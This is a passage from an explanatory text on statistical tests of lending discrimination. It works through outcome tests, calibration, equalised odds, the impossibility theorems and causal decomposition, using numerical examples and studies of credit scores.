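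Some examiners were much more lenient than others. Suppose a strict examiner lends to 600 of 1,000 applicants and earns the firm £160,000, while a lenient one lends to 700 of 1,000 similar applicants and earns it £180,000. The extra 100 borrowers are the marginal ones, whose approval depends on who reads their applications. They earn the firm £20,000, or £200 each. That is less than the average of £267 from the strict examiner's borrowers, as one would expect of people whom only a lenient examiner approves.

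Dobbie and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this calculation to 45,507 first-time applicants and 254 examiners. The lender made £197 on each marginal applicant born in Britain and £570 more on each marginal immigrant. It made £340 on each marginal younger applicant and £348 more on each marginal older one. Examiners were therefore turning away immigrants and older people who would have been more profitable than others they approved. Profits on marginal men and women did not differ significantly. Comparing average profits would have put the gaps at only £102 for immigrants and £88 for older applicants. It would also have suggested a bias against women that did not appear in the better test.

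The examiners' pay is a likely explanation. Their bonuses rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months, but most of the firm's profit came from customers who topped up their loans over the next year or two. Immigrants and older applicants were more likely to miss early payments than other people who were just as profitable in the long run. Early defaults among marginal applicants did not differ significantly between groups, so the examiners seem to have applied the same standard to everyone. That standard did not serve the firm's long-run profit, and it disadvantaged immigrants and older applicants more than others. The profit test can therefore detect unequal treatment even when examiners are not prejudiced.

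This method requires random assignment and examiners who differ in leniency, and a lender whose software applies one fixed cut-off has neither. Gaebler and Goel propose a test that needs only approval and repayment rates. It indicates discrimination against a group when lenders approve its members less often than other applicants and the members they approve repay more often.

Under a single cut-off, a safer group will normally have more approvals and better repayment than a riskier one. If a group has fewer approvals but better repayment, that suggests it faced a higher cut-off. In the earlier example with three levels of risk, group B had fewer approvals and worse repayment under both policies, so the test would be inconclusive, even though one of the policies was discriminatory. If the lender raised B's cut-off to 95%, B's default rate would fall to 5%, below A's, and the test would detect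 the double standard. When groups differ a lot in risk, the test can detect only severe discrimination.

Gaebler and Goel prove that the combined test is right if group B's share of applicants steadily rises, or steadily falls, as the chance of repaying increases. They found that this condition roughly held in data from an online lending platform and three other settings. In simulations based on those data, the combined test was nearly always right when it gave an answer, while comparing success rates alone often indicated discrimination against the favoured group. They also applied both tests to searches during 2.8 million police stops in California. Success rates alone suggested discrimination against white people in about a third of police agencies, contrary to most research. In Gaebler and Goel's 2024 preprint, the combined test suggested discrimination against Black people in 33 of 56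 agencies.

### Scores that leave out information

Calibration can hide discrimination if the lender controls what goes into the score. Suppose the two-band lender knows each applicant's band but ignores it, and gives everyone in a group the group's average chance of repaying, 81% in A and 72% in B. Each score is correct on average for its group. If the lender requires a score of at least 80%, it approves all of group A, including 300 people with a 60% chance of repaying, and refuses all of group B, including 400 people with a 90% chance.

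*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a general method for building a calibrated score that discriminates. The lender groups low-risk and high-risk people together and gives everyone in the group its average risk. In a segregated city, a lender can do this without recording race by scoring people by neighbourhood and ignoring their individual records. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) notes that redlining worked in much the same way. Lenders used coarse information, usually the neighbourhood, to deny loans to well-qualified members of minorities.

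The profit test can miss this too. If the lender offered loans to everyone in group B at the break-even rate for a 72% chance of repaying, it would charge 38.9% and earn nothing on average. It would pass the test, but 400 people who should have paid 11.1% would be covering the losses on the other 600. To detect this, a tester would need the information the lender ignored and would have to check whether it separates good borrowers from bad ones within group B.

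### Thin files

Lenders can also lack this information without choosing to. For example, two groups of 1,000 applicants might be equally creditworthy, with half of each group safe (a 95% chance of repaying) and half risky (a 55% chance). The lender can't tell which applicants are safe and has to rely on their credit files. Group A's long files sort applicants correctly 90% of the time, compared with only 60% for group B's thin files.

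| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Look safe on file | 450 safe, 50 risky | 300 safe, 200 risky |
| Share of these who repay | 91% | 79% |
| Look risky on file | 50 safe, 450 risky | 200 safe, 300 risky |
| Share of these who repay | 59% | 71% |

The 91% comes from 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55%, and the 79% from 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 55%. A lender that uses these percentages as its scores has a calibrated model. If it requires a score of at least 85%, it approves half of group A and nobody in group B. It refuses 50 safe applicants from group A and all 500 from group B, although the two groups have the same risk.

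The lender has applied one cut-off, based on correct predictions. It may not know anyone's group, since it can see which files are thin without knowing this. It has made no loans to group B, so there are no profits or default rates to compare. If better information made group B's files right 80% of the time, its best-looking applicants would score 87%, and the lender would approve 500 of them.

A thin file can also help applicants get approved. If the lender required only a 70% chance of repayment, it would approve everyone in group B but only half of group A. Group A would then have a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate (91% against 75%), so Gaebler and Goel's test would wrongly indicate discrimination against A. They acknowledge that the test has this weakness when one group is much easier to assess than the other. The condition it relies on fails here because everyone in group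 B has a middling score, while all the highest and lowest scores are in group A.

A score that leads to a more equal outcome can fail a calibration test. Suppose the score ignored how thin a file was and treated everyone who looked safe alike. These 1,000 people, 500 from each group, would all score 85%, because 850 of them would repay, and the lender would approve half of each group. But the score would not be calibrated, because 91% of the approved applicants from A would repay and only 79% of those from B. If the lender charged them all the same interest rate, it would also earn less on loans to group B. Coots and colleagues found this pattern for Black borrowers. Thin files could produce it, although nothing in the audit shows that they did.

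### How noisy real credit scores are

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tested whether a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, was equally accurate for different groups of US mortgage applicants. They linked credit records for 50 million people to data on their homes, names and addresses. To get around selective labels, they looked at whether applicants, including those refused a mortgage, later fell 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. The score predicted this less well for some groups, with an AUC 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for applicants in the bottom quarter of incomes than for everyone else.

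One possible reason for the gap was that the scoring models suited the majority better. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 pieces of information from each credit report. They then trained a separate model for each group and tried giving small groups more weight. Neither step narrowed the gap much.

Differences in the credit files themselves mattered more, accounting for roughly half of the gap in predictive power between minority and other applicants. The credit score's AUC was 0.72 among people with one or two accounts and 0.85 among those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Scores were also less informative for people who had seriously defaulted before, another group in which minority applicants were over-represented. The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no past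 defaults, perhaps because those with less stable incomes are more exposed to sudden shocks that can't be predicted from a credit file.

Blattner and Nelson estimated how noisy credit scores affect applicants by modeling a lender that weighs the score against everything else it knows. They estimated that lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. If scores were as precise for minority applicants as for others, the minority approval rate would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half the approval gap. Nearly half of this increase would come from lenders no longer refusing people whose true risk met their standard. In a second simulation, the lender used only the credit score, and the gap between the groups in such mistaken refusals widened, so the other information lenders collect seems to narrow it.

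These figures are less certain than the measured differences in AUC because they depend on the mathematical model, which holds applicants' true risk fixed and assumes that competition keeps lenders' profits at zero. But they show how much a test of the lender's standards alone might miss. Blattner and Nelson also ran Becker's test at the margin, using the periodic examinations in which US regulators check whether banks serve poorer neighbourhoods. Banks lend more freely there shortly before an examination, so the extra loans show who the marginal borrowers are. Among these marginal borrowers, 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of others defaulted, too small a difference to suggest a double standard. Lenders can apparently apply the same standard to everyone while poor information keeps many creditworthy minority borrowers from meeting it.

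Later studies differ on how far better models could help. Blattner and Nelson concluded that more advanced prediction could not solve the problem because the data were missing. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) compared their machine-learning model with a widely used credit score and found that it was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor-quality data better. It also raised these groups' standing relative to other borrowers. But even a model that makes better use of a sparse credit file has less information than it would have from a full one.

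In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) provide the most extensive evidence on calibration. They linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people, so they did not have to guess anyone's race. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a VantageScore 4.0 of 650, 61% of Black people fell seriously behind on a debt within four years, compared with 47% of white and 39% of Asian people. The score also underestimated differences by family background. At a score of 650, 54% of people whose parents were in the poorest fifth fell behind, compared with 43% of those whose parents were in the richest fifth.

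VantageScore Solutions, the company behind the score, had found no racial bias of this kind in a 2022 study that used postcodes as a proxy for race. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and traced the disagreement mainly to the proxy. Blattner and Nelson had seen different default rates at the same score in data from 2009 to 2017, but their simulations showed that noise alone could produce these differences if the groups' underlying risks differed. A calibration failure therefore doesn't prove that anyone built a bias into the score.

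According to a 2025 abstract of *Credit Access in the United States*, tests based on different definitions of bias gave results in opposite directions, so the failure does not mean that credit scores favour Black people in every sense. When Bakker and colleagues compared people who later had the same repayment record, they still found gaps between groups in their earlier scores.

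## Comparing error rates, and why the tests conflict

A calibration test compares how often people with the same score repay in each group. An error-rate test compares how often the lender rejects people in each group who would repay, and how often it approves people who would default. A score that passes the calibration test usually fails the error-rate test, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

### Equalised odds and equal opportunity

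Equalised odds is the criterion that groups have equal approval rates among people who would repay, and equal approval rates among people who would default:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The two-band lender fails on both counts.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 810 | 720 |
| Approved among these | 630 (77.8%) | 360 (50%) |
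| Would default | 190 | 280 |
| Approved among these | 70 (36.8%) | 40 (14.3%) |

Members of group A are more likely to get a loan whether or not they would repay it.

A weaker criterion, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay. The two-band lender could meet it by approving about 333 low-band applicants from group B. It would then approve 77.8% of the people in each group who would repay, but also 61.9% of those in group B who would default. It could instead refuse 250 high-band applicants from group A, which would lower the approval rate among A's would-be repayers to 50%, the same as B's, without helping anyone in B.

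Researchers don't all measure equal opportunity on the same outcome. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) tests consumer loans for equal opportunity but treats default as the outcome to detect, so it compares the share of future defaulters that a model detects in each group. The two-band lender detects 63.2% of them in group A and 85.7% in group B. By that measure, its score works better on group B, although half of B's good payers can't get a loan.

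Comparing error rates can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in approval rates. In the thin-file example, both groups were equally creditworthy, and a lender that ignored how thin a file was would approve half of each. But it would approve 61% of the good payers in group A and 53% in group B, and 18% of the defaulters in group A and 42% in group B. Group B would get loans at the same rate as group A, but more of its loans would go to people who default.

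### The 2003 credit scores

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed both criteria and tried them on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003. They counted anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months as a defaulter. Like Blattner and Nelson's measure, this one covers people whom a given lender refused, so selective labels are less of a problem.

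They imagined a lender that breaks even on people with an 82% chance of avoiding default, which was the average chance for people with a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. The lender could earn the most by setting a separate cut-off for each racial group, and they compared the profit under other rules with that maximum.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
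| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With the same cut-off for every group, among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Equal opportunity removed that gap at less than a quarter of the cost of demographic parity.

Equalised odds cost the lender more because the scores predicted default more accurately for white people than for minorities. To equalise both rates, the lender had to judge every group only as accurately as the group whose defaults the scores predicted worst. It also had to set two cut-offs for each group, approving everyone above the higher one and a random share of the people between them.

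Hardt and colleagues considered this cost a useful incentive. When a lender uses one cut-off, its lack of information hurts good payers with uninformative files. Under equalised odds, the lender loses profit instead, and it can reduce that loss by collecting better data. The profit figures are only illustrative, because they assume that a lender gains the same amount from every good borrower and loses about 4.6 times as much on every defaulter, which no real lender does exactly.

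### When refused applicants have no outcome

Both error rates depend on people the lender refused. In the two-band lender's loan book, everyone who repaid had been approved, so the approval rate among known good payers is 100% in each group. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair a credit algorithm is for all applicants.

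Without further assumptions, a tester can give only a range for the share of good payers the lender approved. In group B, the lender approved 360 applicants who repaid and refused 600 others. If all 600 would have repaid, it approved 360 of 960 good payers, or 37.5%. If none would have, it approved 100%. The range for group A is 67.7% to 100%, so the tester can't tell which group's good payers had the lower approval rate.

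The tester must also make the same assumption about the missing outcomes in every calculation. If none of B's refused applicants would have repaid, the approval rate among B's defaulters is 40 out of 640, or 6.3%. This is the only figure compatible with the 100% approval rate among B's applicants who would repay. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) applies the same rule to a related question, whether a lender could make its algorithm fairer without losing accuracy, and assumes nothing about how the lender chose its borrowers.

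Getting a narrower answer requires stronger assumptions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a model to predict the outcomes of refused applicants. This works if refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same file. But the two-band lender has no approved applicants in the low band to learn from. If the tester's model applied the high band's 90% repayment rate to the low band, it would estimate the approval rate among good payers at 70% in A and 40% in B. These are the lender's overall approval rates, so the error-rate test would become a test of demographic parity.

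Some low-band loans would help, but only if the lender had not picked the borrowers for reasons missing from the file. Suppose an employee approves 100 of B's low-band applicants who can explain a problem in their credit record, and 80 of them repay. The model would then predict that 80% of the other 500 would repay, when only 56% would.

Another correction uses the chance assignment of applicants to examiners, as at the British lender that Dobbie and colleagues studied. Suppose one very lenient examiner approves 950 of 1,000 typical applicants from group B, and 690 of them repay. Then between 69% and 74% of all B applicants would repay, depending on how many of the 50 refused applicants would have repaid. If a stricter examiner approves 40% of B applicants and 90% of those repay, the good payers approved make up 36% of all B applicants. The stricter examiner therefore approves between 36/74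 and 36/69 of good payers, or 49% to 52%, close to the true 50%.

The calculation assumes that applicants are randomly assigned to examiners and that the examiner doesn't affect repayment, for instance by setting the loan's price or chasing late payers. If even the most lenient examiner approves only 60% of applicants, the tester must also assume that the trend from strict to lenient examiners continues among applicants nobody approved.

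A lender that relies on software alone can instead approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that such a sample has economic and social costs. If the two-band lender approved one in twenty of its 900 refused applicants, about 18 of the 45 would default. The sample would include only 30 people from group B, so chance alone could put B's estimated approval rate among good payers between about 44% and 59%.

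### Why the tests conflict

Knowing every outcome would not end the difficulty. Take a group of N applicants and let

- p be the share who would repay,
- v be the share of approved applicants who repay,
- t be the approval rate among people who would repay,
- f be the approval rate among people who would default.

The lender approves t × p × N good payers. They make up a share v of everyone it approves, so it must also approve t × p × N × (1 − v)/v defaulters. Dividing by the number of defaulters in the group, (1 − p) × N, gives

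f = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − v)/v] · t

For group A this is 4.26 × 0.111 × 0.778, or 36.8%. For group B it is 2.57 × 0.111 × 0.5, or 14.3%. Both match the table.

If the lender makes v and t the same in both groups, p/(1 − p) is the only term that can still differ, so f must be 1.66 times as high in group A as in group B. The lender can equalise any two of v, t and f, but the third will then differ because the groups' repayment rates differ.

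*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derived this equation to settle a dispute about criminal justice. In 2016 ProPublica, a news organisation, reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, its developer, replied that Black and white defendants rated high-risk reoffended equally often. Both claims were correct, because 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants in the disputed Florida data reoffended, and with rates that different, a tool that met Northpointe's criterion could not also meet ProPublica's.

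Under the equation, the conflict disappears in two cases: when both groups have the same repayment rate, or when no approved borrower defaults, which makes (1 − v)/v zero. It also shrinks as the two repayment rates get closer. If 80% of group B and 81% of group A would repay, equal v and t would leave a gap in f of only about two percentage points.

Chouldechova's criterion, an equal v in both groups, is called predictive parity. It differs slightly from calibration. The score in the earlier example with three levels of risk was calibrated, but B's borrowers defaulted twice as often as A's.

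Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any cut-off. They wanted scores to be calibrated in each group, and to have the same average in both groups among people who would repay and among people who would default. Call those averages s₁ and s₀. In a calibrated group, the average score of all applicants equals the share who repay, so

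p = p · s₁ + (1 − p) · s₀, and therefore s₀/(1 − s₁) = p/(1 − p)

If both groups have the same s₁ and s₀, the left side is the same for both, so p must be too. The only exception is a perfect score, with s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, for which the left side is undefined. The two-band lender's good payers have average scores of 0.83 in A and 0.75 in B, and its defaulters have average scores of 0.71 in A and 0.64 in B. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the groups' repayment rates are nearly equal.

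Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds. A group's approval rate is p · t + (1 − p) · f, where p is the share of the group who are good payers, t is the share of good payers approved, and f is the share of bad payers approved. Equalised odds requires t and f to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, their approval rates then match only when t equals f, which means the lender's decisions are no better than chance at telling good payers from bad.

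The same arithmetic applies to a loan officer who works from memory rather than with software, whether or not the officer is prejudiced. The opposite results in Bakker and colleagues' credit-bureau study are an example from practice.

### What equalised odds would cost the two-band lender

The two-band lender can reach equalised odds while keeping its score. In group A, it would approve about 518 of the 700 high-band applicants, chosen by lottery. In group B, it would approve all 400 high-band applicants and about 91 from the low band. In both groups it would then approve 57.6% of the people who would repay and 27.3% of those who would default.

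| | Original rule | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, A | 700 | 518 |
| Approved, B | 400 | 491 |
| Good payers approved, both groups | 990 | 881 |
| Defaulters approved, both groups | 110 | 128 |
| Repayment among approved, A | 90% | 90% |
| Repayment among approved, B | 90% | 84.4% |

The adverse impact ratio rises from 0.57 to 0.95, but the lender makes 109 fewer loans to people who would repay and 18 more to people who would default. It turns away 182 high-band applicants from group A while approving 91 riskier applicants from group B.

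The lender could also equalise the rates at other levels, such as by approving everybody. But at any level between the extremes other than this one, it would have to use the score less well than it could in at least one group. A more informative score would reduce the cost to the lender, which is the incentive Hardt and colleagues had in mind.

### The dispute over which criterion matters

The theorems show that a lender can't satisfy every criterion, but they don't show which one to give up. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration is the only criterion that fairness might require. The argument uses an imaginary case in which everyone receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor reads each coin's label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half.

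| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 marked 0.75, 8 marked 0.125 | 10 marked 0.6, 10 marked 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Heads correctly predicted | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The predictor ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant information, so it seems perfectly fair. Yet it violates every criterion on Hedden's list of eleven except calibration, including equalised odds and demographic parity, even though the same share of coins lands heads in each room. Hedden concludes that fairness can't require any of the violated criteria, although a violation may still be evidence that something is wrong.

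Hedden argues for calibration on the grounds that if a score corresponded to a 90% chance of repaying in one group and a 70% chance in another, lenders who took it at face value would be treating people differently because of their group. But calibration may sometimes require the predictor to use group membership. If the coins had no labels, but everyone in one room had a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in the other had a coin with a 0.3 chance, only a prediction based on the room would be calibrated. In such cases, Hedden would rather give up blindness to the group than calibration. The law decided much the same choice for the online platform that Coots and colleagues audited.

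Hedden accepts that rooms are unlike races, since room membership has no history of oppression behind it and doesn't affect how a coin lands. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply by Hertweck, Viganò, Heitz and Loi, who argue that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints.

The analogy is also weaker for credit scores because, unlike a coin's chance of landing heads, a borrower's estimated chance of repaying depends partly on how much is in their file. Someone with a thin file whom a lender gives a 79% chance of repaying might score 91% or 59% with a fuller record. So unequal error rates in lending, unlike those in the coin example, may point to gaps in the records that lenders and credit bureaus could fill.

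Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, questions whether calibration provides even the protection Hedden describes, because everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose that among the 400 high-band applicants in group B, the 200 who live in the city repay at a rate of 95% and the 200 in the countryside at 85%. The score is calibrated for group B as a whole, but it understates the city applicants' chances of repaying and overstates those of the rest. The definition of calibration doesn't specify which group's repayment rate a lender should apply to a particular woman from the city. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

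A score could be calibrated for every possible group only if it made no errors, because otherwise one could define a group of the people it gets wrong. Hu argues that other group criteria have the same problem. For example, error rates can be equal for men and women but differ between Black women and white women.

Hu's objection therefore applies to both sides of the dispute. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends error rates on different grounds. Calibration concerns what a lender should believe about an applicant, but fairness mostly concerns what the lender does, which also depends on how harmful each mistake would be. In Hellman's example, a baby had been in a house where someone found a live bat. The doctor thought it very unlikely that the baby had rabies but recommended treatment anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal.

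Hellman therefore compares the ratio between the two error rates in each group. The two-band lender refuses 22.2% of A's good payers and approves 36.8% of A's defaulters, a ratio of 0.6. In group B it refuses 50% of good payers and approves 14.3% of defaulters, a ratio of 3.5. The lender seems more worried about losing good customers in group A, but more worried about lending to bad ones in group B.

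Hellman acknowledges that this appearance can be misleading. The lender uses the same cut-off for both groups, and the ratios differ because more of B's applicants are in the low band. Error rates also depend on who applies. If an advertisement attracted another 190 people from group A who were certain to default, and the lender refused them all, the approval rate among A's defaulters would fall from 36.8% to 18.4%. This would nearly close the gap with group B, even though the lender had not changed how it treated anyone.

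Hellman treats unequal error ratios as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness. The data may be wrong, or the lender may be compounding an earlier injustice. In the earlier example, another lender's overcharging put 150 of B's applicants in the low band, and that overcharging accounts for about half of the approval gap between the two groups' good payers. Prompting an investigation seems the most defensible use of error rates in lending, because they measure how many creditworthy people a policy turns away, even when they can't establish who is to blame.

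Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness, so the conflict between calibration and equal error rates is not a trade-off between two things that both matter. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker condition related to calibration in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, one that is compatible with equalised odds. Beigang (2023) tries to reconcile the conflicting criteria using causal ideas in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*.

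Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same prospects of benefit or harm, regardless of morally arbitrary traits such as race. This principle helps to explain the disagreement, because its implications depend on what justifies a loan. If the justification is actual repayment, the principle leads to equalised odds. If it is the risk a lender can see when it decides, the two-band lender has done nothing wrong under the principle.

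Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects to most of the criteria because they define bias as a departure from profit maximisation. A lender that maximises profit could meet them while leaving a disadvantaged group no better off. Kasy would study how the effects of automated decisions on people's welfare differ between and within groups.

### The case for error rates in credit scoring

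Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, recommend equalised odds for lenders because wrongly refusing applicants and wrongly approving them both cause harm. A good payer who is refused misses an opportunity, while a borrower who defaults ends up with debts and a damaged credit record. Demographic parity ignores whether the additional borrowers can repay. Predictive parity lets a lender approve most of one group's good payers and few of the other's, and ordinary machine-learning models tend to come close to it without special effort.

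One study tested eight methods of making models fairer on seven sets of credit data, each with between 1,000 and 307,511 records, treating applicants under 25 as the group to protect. The method that reverses decisions near the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group reduced the gap in error rates by about 75% but cost about 31% of profit. The adjustment proposed by Hardt and colleagues cost about 60% of profit and left the gap 11% wider when applied to new data.

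Lenders could bring the gap below 0.2 at an average cost of 4.9% of profit, while eliminating it cost more than 35%. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at fairly low cost. But 0.2 is a lenient standard. The two-band lender scores 0.25, only slightly above it, even though it approves 78% of one group's good payers and 50% of the other's.

Another flaw in their measure is that it averages the gap in approval rates among good payers with the gap among defaulters, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. In the thin-file example, group B's approval rate is 8 points lower among good payers and 24 points higher among defaulters. The lender rejects good payers and approves defaulters more often in group B, but the measure is only 0.08, half of what it would be without the cancelling.

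Across the models they tested, the measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the gap in approval rates, and they concluded that lenders need to track only one of the two. This surprising result may be partly explained by the fact that the measure averages approval gaps, so it naturally resembles the overall approval gap. The result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because two gaps can shrink together without both reaching zero.

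### Two lenders that no error rate can tell apart

Hardt and colleagues did not regard their own criterion as proof of fairness or unfairness, and they gave an example to show why. In it, a lender knows applicants' financial history and the language they speak at home. Within each group, language is unrelated to repayment. But language indicates which group an applicant belongs to, and the groups repay at different rates, so the lender can predict repayment better by using language as a proxy for group.

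A second lender knows only applicants' incomes. Income alone determines the chance of repaying, and one group earns more on average. Most people would call the first lender's method profiling and the second's ordinary underwriting.

Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that group, score and repayment follow the same pattern at both lenders. Both scores are calibrated, and both fail equalised odds by the same amount. Any test that uses only these three variables gives the same result for both lenders. Adding language, financial history and income to the data would help distinguish the lenders only if the tester also knew, or assumed, which of these variables affect repayment and which only reveal the applicant's group.

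## Drawing a causal graph of the decision

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. To draw one, a tester has to make assumptions about causes that can't be derived from approval rates or error rates. The tester still needs these assumptions when comparing applicants with the same income, as two more invented lenders show.

### Two lenders with the same approval rates

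Suppose that 70% of group A's applicants and 50% of group B's have high incomes, and that Lender 1 and Lender 2 both have these approval rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 90% | 80% |
| Low income | 30% | 20% |
| All applicants | 72% | 50% |

Lender 1 considers income and group. At either income level, its approval rate is 10 percentage points lower for B than for A. Lender 2 considers income and cash reserves (savings that would let a borrower keep paying after losing a job) but not group.

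| | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Lender 2's approval rate with reserves | 95% | 50% |
| Lender 2's approval rate without reserves | 45% | 0% |
| Share of A with reserves | 90% | 60% |
| Share of B with reserves | 70% | 40% |

Lender 2 has exactly the same approval rates as Lender 1 for each group at each income level. Among high-income applicants, it approves 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90% of group A and 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 45% = 80% of group B. Among low-income applicants, it approves 0.6 × 50% = 30% of A and 0.4 × 50% = 20% of B.

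A regression that controls for income will therefore show a gap of 10 points at both lenders. The gap at Lender 1 is a penalty for belonging to group B, while the gap at Lender 2 comes from a difference in reserves that the tester has not recorded. If the tester obtains data on reserves and compares applicants with the same income and reserves, the gap stays at 10 points at Lender 1 and disappears at Lender 2.

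The lenders' causal graphs contain different routes from group to decision:

- Lender 1: group → decision, and group → income → decision
- Lender 2: group → income → decision, group → income → reserves → decision, and group → reserves → decision

Members of B have less saved than members of A with the same income, perhaps because fewer of them get help from their parents, so the graph has an arrow from group to reserves.

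### Splitting the gap into effects

A structural causal model turns the arrows into equations. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define it as a set of observed variables, a set of background variables that none of the observed ones affect, and a function for each observed variable. The function calculates the variable from those with arrows pointing to it and from the background variables. With G = 1 for group B and 0 for group A, the two lenders fit these equations:

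- High income: I = 1 if U₁ < 0.7 − 0.2G
- Reserves: R = 1 if U₂ < 0.6 + 0.3I − 0.2G
- Lender 1's decision: D = 1 if U₃ < 0.3 + 0.6I − 0.1G
- Lender 2's decision: D = 1 if U₃ < 0.45I + 0.5R

The background variables U₁, U₂ and U₃ are random numbers between 0 and 1 that represent everything else that matters, such as schooling, illness and the rest of the file. Under this model, a woman in group B with U₁ = 0.6 has a low income but would have had a high one in group A.

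Let W be the variables that group affects, such as income and reserves. Let D(g, W(g′)) be the decision when the lender treats an applicant as a member of group g, but the applicant's finances are what they would have been in group g′. Then, for members of group A,

direct effect = P[D(A, W(A)) = 1] − P[D(B, W(A)) = 1]

indirect effect = P[D(B, W(A)) = 1] − P[D(B, W(B)) = 1]

The direct effect is the part of group membership's effect on the decision that does not pass through other variables in the graph, and the indirect effect is the part that does. If Lender 1 applied B's approval rates to applicants with A's incomes, it would approve 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%. The direct effect is therefore 72 − 62 = 10 points, and the indirect effect is 62 − 50 = 12 points. For Lender 2, the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect is the full 22 points.

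Gaps can also have a spurious part, which comes from variables that go with group membership without being effects of it. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants over 40 and 60% of younger ones, and that 60% of A's applicants but only 40% of B's are over 40. It will approve 72% of A and 68% of B, although changing people's group would not change their age or the decision. In symbols,

spurious effect = P[D(B, W(B)) = 1 | G = A] − P[D(B, W(B)) = 1 | G = B]

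The three effects add up to the gap in approval rates. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, use the same decomposition with different signs and credit it to earlier work by Zhang and Bareinboim.

The split can depend on whose finances the calculation uses. Suppose Lender 1 approved 70% of B's high-income applicants and 30% of its low-income ones. Its overall approval rates would still be 72% for A and 50% for B, but the penalty would apply only to high earners. Because a larger share of A's applicants are high earners, the direct effect would be 14 points for people with A's incomes and 10 points for people with B's. A tester who reports a direct effect should therefore say whose finances the calculation used.

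### Models that never see race

When software decides from the file alone, changing G without changing the file doesn't change the decision, so the direct effect of G is zero by construction, however large the gap between groups. The dispute is then about which indirect paths a lender may use. Lender 2's gap has three parts.

| Path | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|
| Group → income → decision | 9 points |
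| Group → income → reserves → decision | 3 points |
| Group → reserves → decision | 10 points |

The 9 points, for example, come from the 20-point difference in the share with high incomes, multiplied by the 0.45 that a high income adds to the chance of approval. Lender 2 might defend all three paths by arguing that income and savings help people repay. A critic might accept the paths through income but object that the last one penalises people for having poorer parents. We can use the equations to calculate how many points each argument concerns, but not to decide who is right.

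Removing group membership from a model can even create a gap between groups. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that notices that aggressive drivers prefer red cars. Members of one race, group B, also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and 20% of each are aggressive. All the aggressive drivers have red cars, as do 10% of the other drivers in A and 40% of those in B. Half of all drivers of red cars are then aggressive. An insurer that sees only the car's colour will estimate the average risk of aggression at 14% in A and 26% in B, although it is 20% in both. If the insurer also knew each driver's group, it could take into account that a red car is weaker evidence of aggression in B, and its estimate would be 20% for both groups.

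### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues propose a criterion that blocks every path. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's decision would have been the same had their group been different, with everything that group membership affects changed accordingly. For a member of group B with file x,

P(D_{G←A}(U) = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(D_{G←B}(U) = 1 | X = x, G = B)

and the same must hold for members of A. The subscript G←A means that the tester sets group to A in the equations and recalculates everything downstream.

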